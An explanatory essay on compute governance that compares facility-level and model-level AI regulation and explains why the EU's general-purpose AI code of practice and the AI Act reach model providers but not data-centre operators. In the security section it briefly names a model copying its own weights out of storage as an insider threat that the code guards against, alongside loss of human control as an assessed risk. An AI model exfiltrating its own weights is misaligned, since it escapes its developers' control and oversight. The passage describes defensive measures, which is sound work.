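# Government oversight of AI data centres, and why the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI does not provide it

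## Why large data centres are a point of control for AI

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence through the model, which is the trained program a company offers its customers, or through the data centre, which is the building full of specialised chips where the company trains and runs that model. Officials who supervise models ask whether a model is safe to sell, while those who supervise data centres ask who is using, for example, 10,000 chips and for what purpose.

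A *facility-level rule* puts duties on a data centre, its operator or its chips, whatever model runs there, while a *model-level rule* puts them on the provider of a particular model, wherever it was trained. The developer of a model knows how it built and tested the model. The company that runs the machines knows who rents them, but may know very little about what its customers are building. The two kinds of rule also cover different cases. If a firm trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff, a rule that applies at the point of sale does not reach it, but a facility-level rule could still cover the chips it uses. A model-level rule can cover a model sold in Europe even if it was trained on another continent, in a building that European officials have no right to enter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025, consists almost entirely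 of model-level commitments.

### Chips, clusters and the companies around them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly a huge number of multiplications and additions, many done at once. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. People in the field call computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They measure a chip's speed in operations per second. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job.

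To train a model, a developer passes data through a neural network and keeps adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model, for users or for further research. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while training an advanced one takes tens of thousands. Inference nevertheless uses most of the world's AI compute because so many copies run at once, so a large data centre may not be training any models. In estimates from around 2021, Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its workload and Nvidia at 80 to 90%.

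Several companies can be involved in one data centre. One owns or builds the site, a compute provider owns the chips and rents them out, usually as a cloud service, and a customer uses them. A customer that develops a model there and places it on the EU market under its own name is also a model provider under the EU's AI Act. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, different companies hold these roles. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing from satellite images, permits and company statements, reports in its survey *OpenAI Stargate* that the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI runs its workloads on it. An official would therefore write to OpenAI to find out whether its next model was safe, but to Oracle to find out who was using the chips at Abilene. At other sites, one company holds more than one role. Meta both owns and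 uses the chips at its Prometheus site. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

### Four properties of compute

The standard version of the idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware comes from a paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They credit T. Hwang with pointing to the role of compute in 2018, in less detail. They argue systematically that compute matters a great deal to what AI systems can do, and that four properties make it easier to govern than any other input.

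Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months, while chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Cheaper chips alone could not account for this growth. Developers were also buying more chips and building larger clusters, which need larger buildings and more power.

That makes compute **detectable**, the first of the four properties. The paper gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A site on that scale needs permits and a power connection, and it is visible in satellite images. The paper also lists exceptions. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, developers might learn to spread one training run over many small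 sites, and satellite images do not distinguish AI from other computing.

Compute is also **excludable**. A chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can shut a user out, even by just disconnecting the network or the power. Nobody can withhold an algorithm in this way once it is public. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Governments usually hold none of the chips themselves, however, so to exclude a user they need legal power over the company that does.

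The third property is that compute is **quantifiable**. Officials can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Researchers' talent can't be measured this way. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which seems right for a site's capacity but too strong for its use. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives the amount a cluster could compute in a month. The operator's and customer's records show how much it did compute, for whom and for what purpose, but checking those records is harder than counting machines.

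Finally, a **concentrated supply chain** produces the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Chip design has since become less concentrated. Google now fills its data centres with its own chips, Amazon deploys its Trainium, and Huawei makes chips for the Chinese market. Advanced chips are still hard to produce, though this bottleneck is loosening. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028.

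The paper also rates the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties. Compute gets "high" on all four. Data, algorithms and the trained model get "low" for detectability, and the trained model also gets "low" for quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the rating of the trained model bears directly on the choice between the two types of rule. A model is a file that someone can copy, steal or post online, and each copy then runs on hardware too modest to attract attention.

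They therefore favour acting before a model is in use. Most product regulation restricts harmful uses or punishes the maker afterwards. With AI, they argue, an authority could not find every deployment of a dangerous model once its weights had spread, and penalties would not deter criminals or hostile states. A small deployment may also do disproportionate harm. One user with a design for a pathogen can pass it on to anybody, and a model that a company uses only internally may have access to private code and even to its own weights. During training, the activity is still large, expensive and confined to a few places.

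The argument applies to large-scale AI and is weaker for smaller systems. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires, and that a narrow system trained on biological data could be dangerous while using very little hardware. They accept this gap because they would leave small-scale computing alone anyway, partly to protect privacy.

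### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The paper groups the ways a government could use these properties of compute under three headings. It describes this grouping as its own, reached by trial and error.

*Visibility* means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI and on what scale. A law may require safety measures for large training runs, but nobody can punish a breach in a run they do not know about. Ways to gain visibility include reading public information about who owns how many chips, requiring cloud companies to report on large customers, keeping an international register of chips, and using technical tools to monitor workloads without exposing customers' data.

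*Allocation* means changing who gets compute. Governments already do this. They pay for public supercomputers so that academics can do research that only large companies could otherwise afford, and since 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations. More speculative proposals include a joint international AI project and deliberate changes to the overall pace of AI progress.

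*Enforcement* means responding when someone breaks a rule. If investigators can trace harmful output to a particular model, the authority could have the compute provider switch the model off, much as police have a hosting company take down a site that sells illegal drugs. Other proposals put the control into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit the links between chips so that no one can join too many into one cluster, or build chips so that a risky run cannot start without the consent of several parties.

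The authors acknowledge that the headings overlap. For example, a government that withholds chips from a company for breaking a safety rule is both allocating and enforcing. Some proposals are much closer to being usable than others. A reporting duty needs a form and an office to receive it, whereas some of the hardware controls still need basic research. The authors disagree about which proposals, if any, would be desirable, and they warn that a regulator's records of everyone's computing would be an attractive target for spies. Oversight of data centres has to start with visibility, because an authority cannot cut off a user it has not identified.

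### From chips to training compute

A simple formula connects the machines in a building with the size of the model that someone could train there:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × share of that peak achieved**

The last term is necessary because chips spend part of their time waiting, for data or for one another. Developers call it utilisation.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size would take about 29 days on 10,000 H100 chips, most of a year on 1,000, and about three days on 100,000. These times assume that each chip achieves 40% of its peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Each chip then performs about 1.42 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so the run needs about 7.0 million chip-hours.

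The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, which it calls the hardware-based approach, in an annex to its July guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. In its worked example, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumes the same peak speed but 50% utilisation, and calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the run of 10^25 FLOP would need 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. The 40% assumed above is somewhat more cautious, and the difference is within the 30% error that the guidelines allow in a provider's estimate.

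The number format matters more, because the guidelines count operations equally at any precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP after 3.5 million chip-hours.

The guidelines offer a second method, which for many language models means multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learned from). Only the developer has those two figures. The hardware formula uses quantities that a data centre operator largely knows: how many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long. The exception is utilisation, which an outsider would have to assume or ask for.

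An operator's total will still not match the legal compute figure for a model. The European Commission tells providers to count, for example, the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even if they later discarded the data. It lets them leave out safety evaluations and exploratory experiments that only informed the researchers. A customer that rents seven million chip-hours may have used much of that time on work that does not count. If a customer splits training between two operators, each operator sees only part of the run.

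### How large the largest sites are

In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware alone. It counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator, using 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb for the distance between them. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of the H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The five sites with the most power also had the most compute, in a slightly different order.

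| Site | Power for computing hardware (MW) | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

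These figures are outside estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an estimate of power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That ranking, from early November, still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Estimating is difficult partly because the sites grow so fast. The largest had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since that summer.

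Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity, too. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt because its Nvidia chips do more computation with the same electricity.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. A list of 86 sites is short enough for an authority, or more realistically a group of authorities, to keep up to date.

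Discouragingly for oversight, the formula and the table together imply that Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under five hours if it gave all its chips to one job and achieved 40% of their peak speed. Such a site seldom needs to work that way, since its operator can divide it among many jobs and customers. 10,000 H100s could do the same work in a month. They would amount to less than 1% of the site's capacity and, by the server figure that Sastry and colleagues use, would draw about 13 megawatts.

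## What the EU code of practice covers, and why it stops at the model provider

Since August 2025 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The articles that contain these duties are short. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but the article does not specify how to do this. The code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

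Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code, while others have to show it by other means. The EU's legislators wrote in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, that such codes have "limited legal effect". Signing the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following an official European standard. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, describes the code as a bridge until such standards exist. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,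 initial signatories released* that signatories could still expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, without a reason for the lower number. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign.

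Of the companies that own the chips at the five largest data centres, Amazon and Microsoft signed the code as model developers and made no commitments about what other companies do with the machines they rent out. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, is not on the list of signatories.

### What signatories agree to do

The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), written by a group that Oliver and Bommasani chaired, sets out three measures: signatories document each model, pass the documentation to those entitled to it, and keep it accurate and secure. Under the copyright chapter they adopt a copyright policy, keep their web crawlers from getting round paywalls, and respect a site owner's machine-readable refusal to have material copied.

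The chapter on safety and security is much longer and applies only to systemic risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text online. A signatory first writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and the precautions each tier requires. For every model, it then identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It always assesses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

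If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed. Measure 4.2 applies this to development as well as release, so a signatory could have to stop a training run. The signatory itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. It explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which it gives by the time the model goes on the market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It also reports serious incidents, within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

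### Where computing power comes in

The code's most direct mention of computing power is in the form that signatories fill in under the transparency chapter. The form covers the compute and energy used in training and inference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This follows Annex XI of the Act, which requires providers to document the computing resources used for their models (for instance the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office has to request these figures and state the legal basis and purpose, according to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*.

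The categories the institute lists do not include where a model was trained or which company ran the machines. An entry of 10^26 FLOP could mean that 100,000 H100s ran at 40% of peak speed for 29 days, or that 10,000 did so for more than nine months. The chips could be in one building or several, and the provider could own or rent them.

Under Measure 1.2, training compute can also be a trigger for tests. Signatories run lighter evaluations at points they choose in a model's life, defined by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or other criteria. A company might test a model each time its training compute doubles, or every few weeks regardless of compute. It must describe and justify these trigger points in its framework. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework and can judge whether the schedule is sensible, but it does not get an ongoing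 record of what a cluster has computed.

Measure 7.5 is more relevant to overseeing data centres. It requires signatories to use the Model Report to tell the AI Office about changes in the wider risk landscape, and one example is a technique that makes distributed training markedly more efficient or feasible. An authority that relied on the size of buildings to find large training runs would want early notice of progress in spreading a run over several sites, and the developers who made that progress are well placed to provide it. The drafters seem to have considered this information fairly urgent. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but its interim report must already include the information required by Measure 7.5. However, distributed training is only one item in a list of examples. The AI Office also receives the news when a model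 is ready for sale, and by then the company may have been using the technique for months.

The remaining mentions concern what a model can do with more computing power, or what the company's own staff need. A signatory may have to update its Model Report when inference compute increases, because a model that works longer on a problem may become more capable. The code treats access to computing power as a possible source of systemic risk for the same reason. Signatories may gather forecasts of compute use as background material. They also commit to giving their evaluation teams enough compute to run tests properly, and to providing computing resources for the people who manage risk.

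### Inspections against theft

Data centres appear in the security part of the chapter. Under Commitment 6, signatories protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. They first define whom they intend to keep out, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. A model that copies its own weights out of storage counts as an insider. The glossary describes an outside group of this kind as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and attack infrastructure already in place.

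Appendix 4.2 covers model weights that the company has not released. Signatories keep an internal registry of every device and location where the weights are stored, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and transport. They decrypt the weights only in temporary memory and, as appropriate, use chips that shield data while computing with it. They restrict physical access to data centres to the staff who need it and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices.

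The signatory carries out or arranges these inspections, which are meant to find intruders or threats such as a hidden device that could copy the weights. They are not data-centre oversight, because no official enters the building and nobody checks what the chips are computing or for whom. The AI Office receives a description of the security measures in the Model Report, together with any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It can learn from these how well the site is secured.

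The terms of the commitment confirm that its purpose is to prevent theft of model weights. A signatory's obligations end when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if the same data centre starts training a larger model the next day. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so the exemption covers more models as open models improve. A signatory may also replace the inspections with another measure that keeps intruders out equally well. These terms would make little sense if the commitment were meant to supervise data centres.

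Many signatories train on rented machines, in buildings where they do not control who enters. To comply with Appendix 4.2 at Abilene, OpenAI would presumably need its contracts with Oracle or Crusoe to specify who may enter the data halls. The code can therefore affect operators that have not signed it, but only as far as their customers insist.

### How the Act sets the limit

The code stops at the model provider because the AI Act duties behind it apply only to providers. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or elsewhere. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge.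 Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. Owning AI chips does not by itself make someone a provider.

Article 51 determines which models carry systemic risk. A model does if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because that comparison is difficult to make, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a data centre with a million chips produces a model above it only if somebody uses enough of that capacity to train a single model. A small cluster can also produce one if it trains the same model for long enough.

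**Article 52** requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before a training run finishes. The notice is probably the earliest official sign of a large training run in the EU's system, but it depends on the company reporting itself. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

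Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires providers of systemic risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Commitment 6 comes from the reference to physical infrastructure, which is why the code mentions data centres.

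Under **Article 56**, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice and aims to ensure that they cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. As amended in 2026, the article requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers those obligations and to publish its view of the code's adequacy. Before the amendment, the Commission could also have approved a code through an implementing act. The legislators removed that power because they thought a text with so little legal effect did not strictly need such an act.

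The European Union did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the definition of provider when it amended the AI Act. The amendments gave companies with high-risk AI systems more time but did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The Commission began enforcing the model duties on 2 August 2026.

### Hosts, laboratories and armies

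As Article 3 is worded, a cloud company that rents 10,000 chips to a developer is not the provider of the resulting model. It has not developed the model or had it developed, since the developer ordered the work for its own purposes, and the model does not go on the market under the cloud company's name. Hosting the finished model for the developer does not make the company a provider either. It becomes one if it builds or commissions a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Amazon is a provider of the models it develops itself and a host at New Carlisle, where Anthropic uses its chips.

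The definition also leaves it unclear whether the duties apply to a customer that never releases its model. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, those with systemic risk, which the recital says should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But the articles place the duties on a provider, and a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may not have placed it on the market. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot create a duty by itself, so it is open to argument whether the duties apply to such a model.

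Article 2 adds to the doubt. It excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. But signatories to the code commit to managing risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The exclusions and this commitment are consistent if the company intends to release the model, because its duties then extend back to training, but if it never releases the model, those duties may never begin. A training run for a model that will be released and one for a model that won't could look identical to the data centre operator, with the same number of chips running for the same number of weeks.

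The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and it does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers systems, meaning finished applications, rather than models, so a provider that sells one model to both the public and an army keeps its duties for that model. A defence ministry that trains a model for its own use would hardly count as a provider, because it supplies nothing commercially. The exclusions may therefore remove some of the largest training runs that a government interested in computing power might want to know about. A new EU rule for data centres would face the same limits on national security.

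### Why data centre operators have no part in it

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter published a statement alongside it, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They mention "challenging legal constraints" without naming them, and they do not discuss data centre operators. The Commission, on its page about the code, also gives no reason for leaving these operators out. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from the legal texts and from what the people involved asked for.

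The drafters' mandate best explains the code's scope. They had to set out how providers can meet Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the result against those two articles. The words "at least" in Article 56 make this a minimum, so the drafters could perhaps have added a chapter for compute providers, but it is hard to see what it would have achieved. A model developer signs the code to show that it is meeting duties it already has. A company that only hosts models has no such duties, so a chapter on checking customers would have been a promise with no law behind it.

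The kind of law the Act is helps explain why it has no duties for hosts. The original Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, and the 2026 amendment rests on the same article. The Act takes its vocabulary from product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a machine is responsible for it when it enters the market. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied this approach to AI systems. Parliament and the governments in the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The final law regulates systems by risk and models by capability. A data centre is neither a system nor a model, and nobody places it on the market as one.

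This explains the thinking well, but it does not show that the EU lacked the power to do more. NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also rests on Article 114 and imposes security duties on data centre operators. The legislators could have included some duty for compute providers in the AI Act or a separate law, if they had wanted one and could argue that differing national rules would disrupt the market.

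So political choice must have played some part, if only because nobody with enough influence asked for such a duty. The evidence for this is thin. When the legislators reopened the Act in 2026, their stated aim was to simplify it and reduce the burden on companies, and they added nothing on data centre operators. There was also outside pressure in the same direction. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that the American administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The chairs, who were free to criticise, named whistleblower protection as an example of a legal gap. They also asked for more staff, a unit to follow technical trends, and regular updates to the code, but not for oversight of computing power. None of this shows that anyone proposed such oversight and lost. It seems more likely that the idea was never seriously considered, which could be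 checked against the records of the negotiations.

### For and against following the model

The best argument for the EU's design is that the five largest data centres, from Colossus 2 to Fairwater Atlanta, are all in the United States. A European rule for buildings would not have covered any of them, but the AI Act applies to the models that companies using these data centres offer in Europe. Another argument is that the provider knows the most about the model.

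The design also spares cloud companies' customers from scrutiny. Most of them are not training anything dangerous, and requiring operators to find out what their customers are doing would affect hospitals, banks and newspapers as well as AI developers. Under the Act, the AI Office can deal with a small number of firms. When drafting the safety chapter, the chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The confidential information involved then concerns those firms' own products, not the work of thousands of other businesses.

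Almost everything the AI Office knows comes from the company it supervises. The provider calculates its own training compute, decides when it has crossed the threshold and reports it. A data centre operator's records of chip-hours would offer a rough, independent check on that number, but the Act does not require operators to keep or hand over such records for this purpose. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would not send the notice, and developers inclined to do this are also the least likely to sign a voluntary code.

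Apart from the notice under Article 52 and the framework that follows it, most information reaches the AI Office when the model is about to go on sale. That may be too late if the danger lies in the training or in the company's own use of the model. The design also works badly if somebody steals the weights, because the thief will not register as a provider and the original developer, whatever its duties, cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines. The operator of those machines might notice a new customer who suddenly needs a few dozen advanced chips, but such a small order would not stand out much.

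These objections are strongest for models that never reach the European market. They are weakest for commercial models from large companies with a reputation to lose, which account for most of what Europeans use today. Rules on data centres would mainly help with models that never reach the European market, and only where some government has authority over the data centre.

### The dispute over 10^25

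Article 51 ties the model duties to a compute threshold, which people close to the law have been calling on the Commission to change since before the duties took effect. In July 2025, the chairs of the safety and security chapter argued that a fixed threshold cannot keep up with the frontier, although the Act defines systemic risk as specific to frontier models. When the legislators agreed on 10^25 FLOP, a handful of models exceeded it, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. Rules intended for a dozen companies would then apply to many models that are far from the frontier.

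An early example was Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, which anyone can download. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training the model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, gives about the same figure for the roughly 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta reported.

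The chairs said the Commission could raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, look for criteria other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. By April 2026 it had not committed itself. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. He also noted the tension between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules. The July 2026 amendment left the threshold at 10^25.

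The chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Even a unit of that size could not read hundreds of Model Reports very carefully, especially as signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies.

*Digital Magazin* objects that compute reveals little about what a model can do, and that an efficient model below the threshold could have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. Sastry and colleagues concede much the same about training compute in general. If developers need less compute each year for a given ability, a higher threshold would exempt some models from the presumption even though they are more capable than those it covered in 2024. The Commission could still designate these models individually, but it would first have to learn of them. The chairs' argument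 seems right about the wording of the Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models of the day. But a model does not become safer when a more advanced one appears, so someone who worries about absolute levels of danger has less reason to accept the argument.

The choice of threshold has a limited effect on the oversight of computing power. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the AI Office would no longer receive automatic notices about training runs between the old figure and the new one, and would lose some of the little it learns about large-scale training. But Colossus 2 could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days if all its chips worked on it at 40% of their peak speed. An authority could not use either figure to decide which buildings to supervise, because both measure the total computation used to train one model, while a building's capacity is the number of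 operations it can perform each second for whoever is renting it.

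## Deciding which data centres to cover

An authority that supervises data centres needs a threshold that operators can compare with their hardware. American officials have set several since 2023. The first was equivalent to about 101,000 H100 chips, and the latest is equivalent to about 758. Much of the gap exists because officials were counting different things for different reasons.

### What to measure

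Total speed is the most direct measure. The operator multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and compares the result with a threshold such as 10^20 operations per second. This works for any make of chip, provided officials specify which operations count. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so about 101,000 of them reach 10^20. In 8-bit operations, about 50,500 do. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger implies about 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, which is above the threshold. If Huawei's chips, like Nvidia's, run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, the site would be below the threshold in 16-bit operations.

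American export controls largely avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Halving the bit length doubles the H100's speed, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format.

Counting chips is simpler, since an inspector can do it with a delivery note or by walking along the racks. But chips get faster, so a limit of 10,000 chips allows more computing with each new generation. Officials can correct for this by counting in H100-equivalents, but the count then becomes a measure of speed again.

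A minimum network speed picks out machines that can work together, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results and slow links leave them waiting. Computing speed alone does not distinguish a cluster built for one job from a warehouse of separately rented servers. However, the network requirement might let an operator near the threshold exempt a whole hall by dividing it into two separate networks.

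Memory matters especially for inference, because a chip that generates text has to read the model's weights over and over. Officials have used memory as a criterion for individual chips. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send certain chips to China and began to judge each case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Compute Law Blog, the change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A rule for data centres could similarly use the total memory bandwidth of their chips.

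Electrical power is easier to estimate from outside, and utilities already meter it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on it would raise a false alarm. Sites such as Colossus 2 and Horinger also differ in how much computing they get from a megawatt. Power is therefore more useful for choosing which sites to look into than for deciding who has legal duties.

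All these measures describe a site's capacity. An authority could instead measure how much computing someone has done there over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, whether to develop models or to deploy them on a mass scale. For example, 3,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in three months, just short of the AI Act's threshold. A threshold based on use does not cover a company that owns many chips but rents them out in small lots. It also requires usage records, and the authority may learn that someone has crossed it only after most of the work is done, whereas a capacity threshold applies from the day the machines are installed.

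### The first American attempt

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). The first required developers of powerful general-purpose models with potential military or other dangerous uses to report on training, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. The second, a facility-level rule, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power.

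The order required Commerce to define which models and clusters counted, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definitions regularly. Until Commerce did so, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by links of more than 100 gigabits a second, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". Two machines could be connected indirectly, through a chain of these links between other machines. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* that the order did not make clear which number format to use when measuring capacity.

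Commerce began with a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system, set out in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to email the Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter if it was acquiring or building a large cluster, or planned to within six months. A training run above 10^26 operations would trigger the same duty. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop notifying the bureau.

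The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Two sites with a fast enough link could therefore count as one cluster. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is how the H100's figure of 989 trillion is calculated. If each pair had counted as one, the threshold would have been about 202,000 H100s. The proposal excluded gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles a chip's advertised speed. It still did not name a number format, so the threshold could mean 101,000 H100s or half as many.

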